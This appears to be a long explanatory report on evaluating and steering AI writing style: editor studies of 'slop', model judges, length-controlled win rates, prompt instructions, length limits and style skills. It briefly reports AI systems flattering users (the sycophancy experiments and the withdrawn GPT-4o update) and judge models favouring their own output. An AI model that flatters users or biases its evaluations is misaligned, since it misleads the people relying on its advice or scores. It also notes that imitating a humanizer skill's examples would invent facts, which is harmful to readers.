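| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |
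| | Coherence | Poor organisation that makes a text hard to follow | 0.51 |
| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or the wrong voice | 0.24 |

Low prose variety falls under structure. Padding falls mostly under density, although the taxonomy puts wordy phrasing under tone. Over-explanation is closest to relevance, which the editors' guide illustrates with someone who asks how to improve a marathon time and gets a paragraph on the health benefits of running. Over-dense prose has no code, so an editor would have to mark it under coherence or tone.

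Three of the copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then worked through news articles and short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the news articles, Claude, GPT-4o and o1-pro wrote others from the same headlines, and the models wrote the rest under instructions to avoid obvious AI habits. The editors first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned one or more codes to each. In the trial round, an average news article (871 words) took 10 to 15 minutes. All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their decisions.

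Pairs of editors often highlighted the same places, with overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80. A pair also gets a full score when neither editor highlights anything, which raises these figures.

The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, an editor called 36% of the texts slop. Two people who each labelled 36% of texts as slop at random would agree 54% of the time, and the editors did little better. They agreed somewhat more about news articles than about search answers. One editor marked 12.6 passages per news article and another marked 3.7, so they may have disagreed partly about how many faults a text can have before it counts as slop.

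The last column of the table uses Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive than kappa to rare codes. By that measure, the editors agreed well on false statements and poorly on repetition, so asking an editor is an unreliable way to measure prose variety. They marked false statements in far fewer texts, however, and AC1 rises when both editors leave a rare code unused. Kappa is between 0.01 and 0.18 for all seven codes, so one editor's labels are a weak basis for scoring a single text.

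### What predicts the verdict

Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for search answers. With both kinds of text combined, all seven codes predicted the judgment. Relevance was the strongest predictor, just ahead of density and tone.

The significant codes in news were relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias, while those in search answers were factuality and structure. The search answers averaged only 55 words, which left little room for digressions, so a wrong fact or a confusing layout may have stood out more.

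These associations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same editors gave the verdicts and marked the faults. The written guide told them to highlight passages if they had answered yes to the question about slop. Shaib and colleagues also analysed each editor's verdicts separately. On news, one editor's verdicts were associated with density, relevance, factuality and bias. Another's were associated with density alone, and no code significantly predicted the third's. Wordiness with little content came closest to being a fault that all three counted against a text.

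The researchers also tested whether a program could predict the verdict from standard measurements. Grammatical features, such as how deeply phrases sit inside other phrases, worked best. Given a slop text and an acceptable one, a program using these features identified the slop 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measurements of vocabulary did not help. This fits the earlier finding that models can change their words while keeping the same sentence templates. The program still got about a third of the pairs wrong, so it can't replace a reader.

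### Whether models can do the editors' job

Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about a third as slop. Of the texts GPT-5 labeled as slop, 38% had the same label from the editors, compared with 34% expected from picking texts at random.

The models also had trouble finding faulty passages. GPT-5's highlights matched less than 20% of the text the editors had marked, and showing it up to five worked examples barely helped. A much smaller Qwen model that the researchers trained for the task matched about 30%.

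When the researchers prompted GPT-5 with one code at a time, it found a fault in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%. However, it marked 374 passages, compared with the editors' 135, and its passages were about half as long. Evidently, a model that marks too few faults under one set of instructions can mark too many under another.

The editors barely agreed with each other's verdicts, so even an excellent fourth editor would probably have matched them poorly. The models' poor match with those verdicts is therefore only limited evidence against the models. The highlights are better evidence, because the editors often chose the same passages and the models usually chose others. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one as a judge needs to check its judgments against people's on the texts in question.

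### What experts change

An expert's edit gives more information than a judgement because it shows what the expert would have written instead. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a co-author of the slop study, led two earlier studies in 2025 that used experts' edits and judgements. The slop study lists the flaws these experts corrected: clichés, poor sentence structure, awkward wording, inconsistent tenses, redundant exposition and a lack of specific detail.

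Cutting or rewording can fix most of these problems, but adding missing detail requires facts that the draft does not contain. If a library notice omits the new opening time, rewording cannot supply it, and a model that tries to may invent one.

Chakrabarty's team also found that models often accept a poor edit as readily as one that experts consider good. The team trained a separate program, the Writing Quality Reward Model, on experts' judgements of paragraphs. When Shaib and colleagues applied it to their own texts, its scores correlated only weakly with the slop verdicts that other experts had given (0.25 for news and 0.15 for search answers).

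Edits are most useful for judging sentences. An editor may improve every line of a story without saying whether the ending works, or every line of a report that answers the wrong question.

### Which of two texts people prefer

In a blind preference test, people choose between two answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which, so nobody has to define quality first. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that runs these tests during ordinary conversations, occasionally prompting users to compare their current model's answer with one from another model chosen at random. Unlike hired raters, these users judge answers to their own questions.

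A leaderboard that compares many models usually turns pairwise choices into ratings. EQ-Bench calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models also use, and presents them as Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons.

An Elo score is relative to the other competitors. The research group Epoch AI warns on its page about the story-writing benchmark *Lech Mazur Writing* that "a model's rating can change without its stories changing" when other models join or leave. A rise in a model's rating over time therefore does not prove that its writing has improved.

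A win rate can also hide how much people disagree. The essayist Gwern cites research in which people disagreed about as many as 35% of comparisons between simple summaries. Averaging their choices favours whatever offends the fewest people, and Gwern argues that this leaves out readers with more demanding tastes. If 60% of readers slightly prefer a bland article and 40% find it unreadable, the article still has a 60% win rate.

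Experts and ordinary readers may be two such groups. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, argues for judging creative writing by qualities such as originality, rhythm and surprise. Its argument against checklists is sound, because a poem can have eight lines, be about the moon and still be dull. But the company has a commercial interest in expert ratings, and its argument includes no measurement of how far experts and the public differ. Juzek and Ward's experiment with "nuanced" and similar words is a hint that the choice of raters matters. To measure the difference, researchers would have to show the same pairs to both groups and publish each group's results separately.

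Readers may also prefer an answer that does them no good. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants, some of whom received advice from an AI system that took their side in a personal conflict. The advice made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship, but they rated the flattering systems higher. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Neither its standard tests nor users' preferences had revealed the problem. Both cases concern flattery, but padding could also raise ratings without helping readers.

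### Models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many writing tests use a language model as the judge. EQ-Bench's Creative Writing v3 is a widely used example. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a model answers 32 prompts three times each, so the judge reads 96 texts. The prompts deliberately cover things that are hard for models, including humour, romance, physical movement through a space and unusual narrators.

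The judge first scores each text against a list of criteria, which gives a rough initial ranking. It then compares texts by models ranked close together, deciding which text is better on each criterion and by how much. The program updates the ratings until they settle. The benchmark also documents a separate measure of repeated words and phrases, which is a useful check on the judge's judgments.

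Rubric scores and Elo ratings are easy to confuse. LLM Stats lists Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 172,190% and a Qwen model with 87.5%. These appear to be an Elo rating of 1,721.9 and a rubric score of 87.5 out of 100, ranked on the same scale.

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* points out that choosing between two texts is easier than scoring one alone, in its description of an earlier test of model judges. A judge that gives nearly everything 7 out of 10 may still be able to pick the better of two stories. That test therefore checked how widely each judge spread its scores, as well as whether it overrated its own writing.

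Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judges often favour their own output, and that different judges can have quite different biases. A leaderboard with a single judge may therefore partly measure how much each competitor writes like that judge. Using several judges from different companies helps, but they could still share a bias if their developers trained them on similar preferences.

Gwern points out that most benchmarks also score each text on its own, so they do not penalise a model for writing the same thing again and again. If a model answers 50 requests for a story with 50 competent detective stories that all have the same twist, a judge that sees one at a time could give every story a high mark. A model judge preferred the stories from OLMo 3's trained versions even though they had lost variety. To detect the repetition, a judge has to see several answers together, or a program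 has to measure how much they differ.

### Correcting for length

Model judges also tend to choose longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, splits the reasons an answer wins into two parts. These are desirability, which covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which does depend on length. A judge may therefore choose a longer answer because it contains more information, whether or not the reader wanted it.

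A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were the same length. One way to calculate it comes from LMSYS (2024), the group behind the chatbot leaderboard now called Arena. It adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

`P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γz)`, with `z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)`

Here `s_A` and `s_B` are the strengths of the two models, σ is again the logistic function, and the coefficient γ measures how much length helps. A program chooses the strengths and γ that best fit all the recorded choices. (LMSYS also rescales z, which the example below leaves out for simplicity.)

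Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 requests, with these invented results:

| Length of A's and B's answers (words) | z | Comparisons | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 0.2 | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| 250 and 250 | 0 | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| 200 and 300 | −0.2 | 100 | 31 (31%) |

Model A wins 556 comparisons, or 55.6%, but its lead comes from writing longer answers. A strength gap of −0.2 and a γ of 3 fit the table. When A's answer is longer, the formula gives σ(−0.2 + 3 × 0.2) = σ(0.4), or about 60%, which matches the first row. With z set to zero, it gives σ(−0.2), or about 45%, so model B is slightly better at equal length.

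The calculation works only because the lengths varied. If A had written 300 words and B 200 every time, it would be impossible to tell whether A won because of quality or length. The formula also assumes that length helps equally on every request, which is unlikely when the requests range from one-line questions to essays.

LMSYS can add terms to the formula for other features, such as the number of headings. Each correction also removes the effect of anything that accompanies the feature, including real benefits. If longer answers won because they included a necessary safety warning, controlling for length would wrongly remove some of the credit for that warning.

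Controlling for length also doesn't show whether the length is right. A comparison of two 300-word answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" would control for length even though both answers were far too long. When an edit is meant to shorten a text, controlling for length leaves out part of the improvement, so it makes sense to compare the texts both as written and at equal length.

### A protocol for comparing two ways of writing

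Suppose the town library wants to know whether a new writing instruction improves its notices. It could run the following test in a few days. The test combines recommendations by Wu and colleagues and by Boggia with lessons from the slop study.

1. **Match the tasks.** Collect about 40 real requests, and have the same model answer each one with and without the new instruction. Give it the same facts and settings both times. Record the exact model, the full prompt and the date. Xiaomi replaced its MiMo model on 25 September 2026 without changing its name, so a test that ran over that date could have compared two models by accident.

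2. **List the claims first.** Before anyone reads the answers, write down what each notice has to contain. For the Sunday opening, the list would have the six claims and the word "may" in the forecast about Saturdays. Mark every item as present, missing or changed, and note any new claims. A notice that leaves out the Monday closure has failed, however pleasant it is to read.

3. **Collect a baseline from the same genre.** Good notices from before the library used AI are better than newspaper articles or a general collection of web pages. Count the patterns of interest in all three sets, then have a person check the program's hits in each. Report how often each pattern occurs and how often it is unwarranted. The aim is to remove the unwarranted uses, so a rate of zero is no better than the human rate if the human writers used the pattern well.

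4. **Keep the raters blind.** Show each pair in random order, without labels, to people who resemble the intended readers. Ask separately which version is easier to follow and which they would rather receive. Then show one version to a new group and ask something practical, such as "On which day is the library closed?" A wrong answer is stronger evidence of a bad notice than a low mark for style.

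5. **Compare at equal length too.** First compare the notices as the model wrote them. Then have the model produce both versions at the same word count, check them against the list of claims again, and repeat the comparison. If the new instruction wins only in the first comparison, its advantage probably comes from length. For a shorter notice that still contains every claim, that may be all the library wanted.

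6. **Report agreement.** Have at least two people judge every pair, and give the raw agreement and kappa for each question. Several ratings of one notice are not independent, so count its majority choice once. With 40 notices and no ties, one version has to win at least 27 before the result passes the usual test for statistical significance. If a model judge takes part, compare its choices with the people's before using it on a larger set. Publish the pairs on which the raters split as well, because a disagreement may come from readers who need different things, such as a regular visitor who wants only the new hours and a newcomer who also needs the address.

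## What instructions in the prompt change

The easiest remedy to test is a sentence in the prompt. The instruction becomes part of the text from which the model predicts each next word, so it makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Boggia writes that prompting "leaves the underlying pressure in place". OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex, for example, has to be in the prompt every time.

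An instruction may have less effect on a stronger habit. Suppose, for illustration, that an instruction divides the odds of a phrase appearing by ten. A 50% chance would fall to about 9%, but a 95% chance would fall only to about 66%.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar pattern when it forbade models to give a particular answer. Models broke the ban in 5% of samples when the answer had less than a 20% chance of appearing without the ban, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%. When models broke the ban, it had lowered the answer's probability much less than when they obeyed, or not at all. A sentence pattern is harder to define than a single answer, but the result suggests that bans work least well on the habits users most want to stop.

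A longer text is more likely to contain a banned pattern. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing one, a 50-sentence report has about a 64% chance of containing at least one.

### Six kinds of instruction

Style instructions differ in how much they leave the model to guess. These examples are for the library's notice about Sunday opening.

| Kind | Example | What the model still has to guess |
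|---|---|---|
| Request for brevity | "Be concise." | What to leave out |
| Word limit | "Use at most 70 words." | Which facts matter most |
| Ban on a pattern | "Don't write 'not just X, but Y'." | What to write instead |
| Positive description | "Give each change in one plain sentence." | What counts as plain |
| Description of the reader | "Regular visitors will read this on the door." | How much detail they want |
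| Sample of the wanted prose | Last year's notice about holiday hours | Which features of the sample to copy |

Even a vague request for brevity has some effect. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) added "Please write as concisely as possible" to the system prompts of older OpenAI models. Their average conciseness score rose from about 45% to 57%, and correctness fell by 1.7 percentage points. The effect varies between models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%.

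Brief answers can also look more reliable than they are. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from source documents, either in one short sentence or in detail. The short answers seemed more faithful to the documents, but a short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. After an adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher.

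Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown" (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". It also recommends giving the reason for a rule. If the prompt explains that a speech program will read the answer aloud, Claude can also avoid unpronounceable symbols that the rule doesn't mention. The guide gives no figures for the effect of either change.

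Describing the reader should reduce over-explanation, but giving a general reading level is a poor way to describe them. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), only 21% to 32% of the passages three models wrote fell within the requested level of difficulty. A more concrete description, such as "they know where the library is", might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

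Anthropic calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to control tone and structure, but recommends varying them so that Claude doesn't copy features by accident. If the only example opens with a question, every answer may too. In the Claude app, users can create a custom style from their own writing, according to Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*. The prompt itself also works as an example, and Anthropic suggests removing markdown from it to get less markdown in the answer.

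### Making a weak instruction specific

The tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces an instruction that Anthropic provides for dense, figurative prose. The instruction defines "mannered prose" as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. It gives literal versions of two example phrases, including "a parameter worth varying" for "a dial worth turning", and explains why such phrases irritate readers. The remedy it gives is to use a literal phrase when one is available. A model can apply that rule to every sentence, whereas "Be concise", as the tutorial points out, doesn't identify which phrases to remove or what should replace them.

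The library's staff might begin with "Write a short, engaging notice about our new hours. Don't sound like AI." The word "engaging" invites adjectives, and the second sentence gives the model nothing it can check. A more specific version could be:

> Write a notice for regular visitors, who will read it on the library door. They know the library but not the new hours. Begin with both changes: open on Sundays, closed on Mondays. Then give the start date, the length of the trial, its cost and the survey result. Keep the "may" in the sentence about quieter Saturdays, because that is only a hope. Give a reason only if a visitor could not guess it. Stop after the last fact. Use at most 70 words.

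This instruction puts the Monday closure first, keeps the one necessary caveat, and excludes the remark about wages and the closing summary. The six claims fit in about 50 words, so the word limit leaves some room. But the instruction is 85 words long, which is longer than the notice, so it is worth writing only if the staff can reuse most of it.

### One line against the corrective contrast

Boggia also tested the effect of adding one line to a prompt for Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The line told the model to write affirmatively and avoid patterns such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It is not X. It is Y"). Each model wrote in Italian on four topics in each of three genres, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with the line added. This produced 72 texts, 12 for each genre and prompt. A program then counted corrective contrasts per 10,000 words.

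| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the extra line | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The result for argument is the strongest and would still be significant after a strict correction for running three tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.017. The result for oratory would not be, and the drop in promotional text could easily be due to chance.

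With the extra line, the three models' average rates of contrast in oratory and argument are close to Boggia's rates for Italian writers, which are about 14 and 12 per 10,000 words. But no single model wrote at the human rate. Sonnet and Opus, the two larger models, used no contrasts, even where one might have helped a speech. Haiku still overused them, though its rate roughly halved. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku must have used about 33 contrasts per 10,000 words in oratory and 52 in argument.

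Boggia says the reduction happened "at fixed content", but didn't measure the content or quality of the texts. The extra line also combined a positive description with a ban, so the experiment can't show which worked.

### Substitutes for a banned pattern

A common worry is that a model will replace a banned pattern with a similar one, such as "X rather than Y" in place of "not Y but X". Boggia's experiment could not detect this, because the program looked for much the same patterns as the prompt had banned. Boggia also warns that paraphrase can easily get round a different technique, which makes particular words less likely, but this is untested too.

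New tics have replaced old ones between versions of GPT and Claude, but those changes came from training. Banning a tic in a prompt may plausibly have the same effect, but nobody has measured it. A good test would ban one way of wording the rejection of a view nobody held, then have people mark every sentence that rejects such a view in any wording.

Naming a pattern may also make it more available to a model. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) gave models instructions such as "do not mention X", followed by unrelated text, and measured how available the forbidden concept was afterwards. It became more available immediately after the instruction, and the effect grew when the unrelated text was longer. Repetition helped models suppress the concept.

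### Instructions that fade in long sessions

Users of programming assistants complain in online forums that a model follows a style rule at first and ignores it an hour later. These reports are anecdotal and rarely include a full transcript. The closest evidence for them is the experiment by Mann and colleagues. It concerned forbidden concepts, though, and models may respond differently to a ban on a sentence pattern.

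Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 follows instructions consistently throughout its context window, the million tokens of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic still recommends repeating a request for brevity near the end of a long system prompt.

A rule can seem to fade even if its effect stays the same. A longer session contains more sentences, so the user sees more violations and remembers them. Some of the text may also come from a model that never received the rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can pass work to helper agents that have their own system prompts, and the user's chosen output style usually doesn't apply to these agents.

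### Missed word targets

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. It combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least").

For exact targets, the score depends on the deviation d, which is the difference between the actual and requested length divided by the requested length:

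`score = 100 · e^(5d)` if the text is too short, and `100 · e^(−2d)` if it is too long

A text that is 20% too long scores 67, and one that is 20% too short scores 37. The scoring penalises short texts more because a user can cut a long one. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, the score for a text 26% too long or 10% too short. When the prompt said "at most", 19 models scored above 90. An upper limit is easier to meet because any shorter text also passes.

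These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones come closer to the requested length. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture*, passages by GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash missed it by 7% to 12% on average. The program let the models try again when they missed the target, and they needed about two attempts per passage.

Models can still exceed an upper word limit when the task is large. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had models turn packets of military documents into planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and cut off longer briefs before grading. Sixteen models wrote at least 30 briefs each, or at least 480 in total, but only 285 briefs stayed under the limit.

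Models miss length targets partly because they have no word counter. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared three small open models' estimates of a text's length with its actual length, and the errors grew as the texts got longer. Within the Qwen3 family, models that estimated length better also tended to keep to targets better.

The unit of a length limit matters too. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) derived rules for shortening GPT-5's answers from the model's behaviour. It lists vague limits, minimum word counts, and limits in sentences or characters as bad strategies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* also recommends clear and concrete length limits. If the length matters, an ordinary program should count the words afterwards.

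### When an instruction removes what the reader needs

A model can follow a style rule and still give a worse answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial rules, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. None of these rules requires a shorter answer, but across seven models, judges who compared the answers side by side rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In one example, a ban on commas shortened Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

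Some of the missing text could have been padding, so the researchers also listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers from three models. The restricted versions contained only about half of those claims. With bullet points banned, answers were 89% as long as the originals but contained only 58% of the claims. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were restricted, also found that the restrictions reduced information more than readability or concision.

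Rules that a company might actually use had a similar effect. Suppressing the preamble, requiring a corporate tone or adding legal caveats made answers 22% to 34% less comprehensive. For the most fragile model, a ban on openers such as "Certainly!" was enough to make answers 40% less comprehensive, so a rule against one kind of padding can remove far more than the padding.

The paper attributes the loss to the model's planning. When a model wrote freely first and then rewrote its answer under the rule, the rewrite kept 59% to 96% of the original length. Base models showed no consistent loss, which suggests that post-training makes full answers depend on a familiar format.

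The models were mostly small and are now old, so current ones may lose less. A less comprehensive answer also isn't necessarily less useful, since some of the lost claims may have been over-explanation for a particular reader. But users could easily overlook a real loss. When a model judge scored each answer on its own, quality dropped by an average of 3.5%, but when the same judge saw both versions, it dropped by 23%. It therefore helps to compare answers with and without a new style rule.

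For some tasks, extra length contains needed content. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit, the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. The scores came from checklists of required points and did not measure style.

### Anthropic's guidance for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the model's answers run longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and that a short instruction is effective at shortening them. Its sample instruction asks for "focused, brief, and concise" responses that keep disclaimers short, spend most of their length on the main answer, and give a high-level summary unless the user wants depth. Reports and other files also tend to be long, so Anthropic suggests a separate instruction against "filler sections, redundant summaries, or boilerplate".

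Anthropic recommends telling Claude when to write progress updates during a long task and what question the first sentence of each update should answer. It also says that examples of the wanted style tend to work better than instructions about what to avoid.

An instruction that improves one model's writing can make a later model's writing worse. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, so an instruction written for those models to avoid bullet points may remove structure the content needs.

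Anthropic recommends using the prompt to control the length of responses from Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The effort setting controls how many tokens Claude uses on a request, including those in the visible answer. But Anthropic's *Effort* says that changing it does not reliably shorten Opus 5's responses and barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's.

Claude Code also has a built-in Concise output style, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in the week of 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude opens with the result when using this style, omits the lead-in, step-by-step narration and closing recap, and answers simple questions in one to three sentences. It still writes at full length for explanations the user wants, error reports, security warnings and confirmations of destructive actions. Claude Code sends the style's instructions with every request, but Anthropic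 notes that nothing enforces them.

The Daily Claude (2026), an unofficial newsletter, summarised Reddit discussions about Opus 5's prose on 20 August, just as the new style came out. One developer had already tried other output styles and system prompts, and had stopped working on side projects to avoid reading the output. Several commenters doubted that output styles would solve the problem. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, but there is good reason for the doubt, because removing the lead-in and the recap would not make the remaining sentences clearer, and another developer complained that Opus 5's sentences barely made sense.

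## Reusable style skills

The library's staff could turn their 85-word instruction into a style skill, a reusable file of writing instructions that a model loads for relevant writing tasks. Some skills also include examples and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that online collections held about two million skills of all kinds by spring 2026, although some skills may appear in more than one collection.

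### How a model loads a skill

The open standard for the format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. This file begins with a header that gives the skill's name and a short description, and the instructions follow. Other files are optional. A skill for the library might look like this:

```
writing-library-notices/
├── SKILL.md          instructions
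├── examples.md       four good notices
├── lifts.md          wording for broken lifts and ramps
└── count_words.py    program that counts words
```

An agent, which is a program that lets a model open files and use other software, loads the folder in stages:

1. When a session starts, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains. The instructions themselves stay on disk.
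2. Someone asks for a notice about Sunday opening. If the model judges that a description fits the request, it opens SKILL.md, and the instructions become part of the prompt.
3. If SKILL.md mentions another file that the task needs, the model opens that too. A notice about opening hours may need the examples, but not the wording for broken lifts.
4. The model can run the word counter without reading its code, so only the result takes up space in the context window.

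The second step depends on the description. Anthropic's guide to writing skills limits descriptions to 1,024 characters and gives "Helps with documents" as an example of one that is too vague. If the library's description mentioned only notices, the model might not open the skill when someone asked for a poster.

Anthropic also recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and linking every other file directly from it. If one reference file links to another, Claude may preview only the first hundred lines of the second.

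Loading files separately can save a lot of space. The skill *Writing Clearly and Concisely* divides William Strunk's 1918 handbook *The Elements of Style* into four files totaling about 12,000 tokens, and most tasks need only the 4,500-token file on composition. But many skills have nothing to load at the third step. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430 skills and found that 60% consisted of a single file.

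An output style in Claude Code, such as the built-in Concise style, skips the matching step because Claude Code sends its instructions with every request. This suits a programmer who wants every progress report in plain English. A skill is a better fit for someone who writes different kinds of documents, such as library notices and grant applications.

### What a skill adds to a pasted instruction

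With a skill, nobody has to find and paste the right text. Everyone at the library can use the same file, and one correction applies to every later notice. If the staff keep old versions, they can also check whether a change in the notices came from a new rule or a new model.

A skill can include material that would be tedious to paste each time, such as several complete examples or house rules for rare situations. It can also include a program, such as a word counter, since no prompt can make a model count words reliably.

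Once the model opens the file, though, the instructions work like pasted ones. The model can still break them, and they can't supply a missing fact.

Unlike an instruction pasted into the prompt, a skill may have no effect because the model never opens it. The benefit also depends on the agent running the model. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in two agents with the same tasks and skills. The skills raised the model's success rate from 43% to 61% in Claude Code, but only from 42% to 53% in OpenHands.

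### Four ways to design a style skill

Style skills differ mainly in what they give the model to work with, and each design can introduce a fault of its own.

| Design | What the model gets | Fault it mainly targets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | Phrases and constructions to remove | Verbal tics | Lost qualifications, or a new uniform style |
| General principles | Rules of good prose, with explanations | Padding | Little change, if the model already knows the rules |
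| Controlled language | Limits on sentences, grammar and vocabulary | Over-dense prose | Monotony |
| A writer's samples | Texts to imitate | Sameness between writers | Exaggerated quirks and invented experiences |

### Pattern lists

Chen's *Humanizer* draws on the list that Wikipedia's editors keep. The version for Hermes Agent, another program that runs skills, has 34 patterns, five of which the Hermes developers added. Most entries name a fault, list words to look for and give a before-and-after example. After rewriting a text, the model has to identify what still makes it look machine-written and revise it again.

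Some entries would improve anybody's prose. "Due to the fact that it was raining" becomes "Because it was raining", which saves four words. Other entries only make a text look less like a model's. One removes hyphens because people use them inconsistently. Its example of good prose includes "a high quality, data driven report", which is no easier to read than the hyphenated version.

Several of the "after" texts contain facts that the "before" texts don't. In one example, the description of a company changes from "appears to have been established sometime in the 1990s" to "founded in 1994, according to its registration documents". A person could make that edit after looking up the documents, but a model that imitates the example without any documents has to invent the year.

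*Humanizer* also calls for opinions, mixed feelings and "some mess". In its demonstration, a 25-word passage about agents that wrote three million lines of code grows to 56 words. The rewrite adds an admission of uncertainty, a guess that the humans were asleep and a closing image of agents working through the night. These additions might improve a personal essay, but they are padding in a report.

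hardikpandya's *Stop Slop* (2026) is much shorter, with seven core rules and two reference files. The rules are easy to apply, but some are too broad. One tells the model to remove "all adverbs", which would turn "Probably yes" into "Yes". Another is "Every sentence needs a human subject doing something." The library could obey it by starting every sentence with "We" or "You", and the notice would be as monotonous as before.

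*noslop*'s developer noticed that such rules can produce their own recognisable style, in which every draft is clipped and full of numbers. The skill therefore has the model draft plainly and then scan twice, once for the usual tics and once for signs that it has applied the rules too strictly. The second scan is a sensible precaution, although its list can also become outdated.

Lists also age quickly because models change. For GPT-6 Astra, a ban on "delve" takes up space without improving the prose, and a list compiled from ChatGPT's output in 2024 won't include Astra's newer habits.

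### General principles

*Writing Clearly and Concisely* includes Strunk's rules to use the active voice, prefer concrete language and "Omit needless words", along with a short list of patterns common in AI writing. Strunk's rules are over a century old and aren't specific to any model. For a finished draft, the skill suggests giving a helper agent the draft and one reference file, so the main model doesn't have to load the file.

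"Omit needless words", like "Be concise", doesn't tell the model which words are needless. Strunk's explanations and examples help, but *The Elements of Style* probably appears many times in a model's training data. Anthropic advises skill writers to include only what Claude doesn't already know, so the most useful part of a Strunk-based skill may be the reminder to edit.

*Prose Craft* addresses the problem of writing without a particular reader in mind. Before drafting, the model works out the document's purpose, who will read it and what conventions those readers expect, unless the user has already decided this. It then sums up its choice in one sentence and picks one of three style guides. A table shows when to load each supplementary file and when to skip it. For example, a long report doesn't need the file on headlines and button text.

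Those questions about the reader are the best defence against over-explanation in any of these skills. Some of the later advice in *Prose Craft* is riskier. It recommends closing paragraphs with an implication and ending sections with "the strongest version of the point", and a model that does this every time will write formulaic prose. It also recommends running Humanizer afterwards. The Hermes version of Humanizer targets quotable lines at the end of every paragraph, so it may remove endings that *Prose Craft* encouraged.

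### Controlled language

Rules based on ASD-STE100, or Simplified Technical English, made Opus 5 intelligible again to the developer in *Pairing with AI #2*. The aerospace industry created this standard in the 1980s so that mechanics who weren't native English speakers would not misread maintenance manuals. According to *About ASD-STE100* by STEMG, the group that develops the standard, it has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. Writers may add technical terms from their own field.

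The output styles for Claude Code are loose adaptations. The developer of the one in *Pairing with AI #2* left out most of the manual because it would have been long and probably too restrictive. L1nefeed's *ASD-STE100 Claude Code Output Style* is a similar file. These are some of its rules:

- Use at most 20 words per sentence in instructions and 25 in explanations.
- Choose one verb for an action and keep it, for example "check" and never "verify" or "inspect".
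- String together no more than three nouns.
- Begin with the result, and stop when the content is complete.
- Copy code, file names, error messages and quotations exactly.

Such rules are suited to fixing over-dense prose. A model that has to use one name for each thing can't call the same message an "acknowledgment" in one sentence and "garnish" in the next. The ban on closing summaries also removes some padding.

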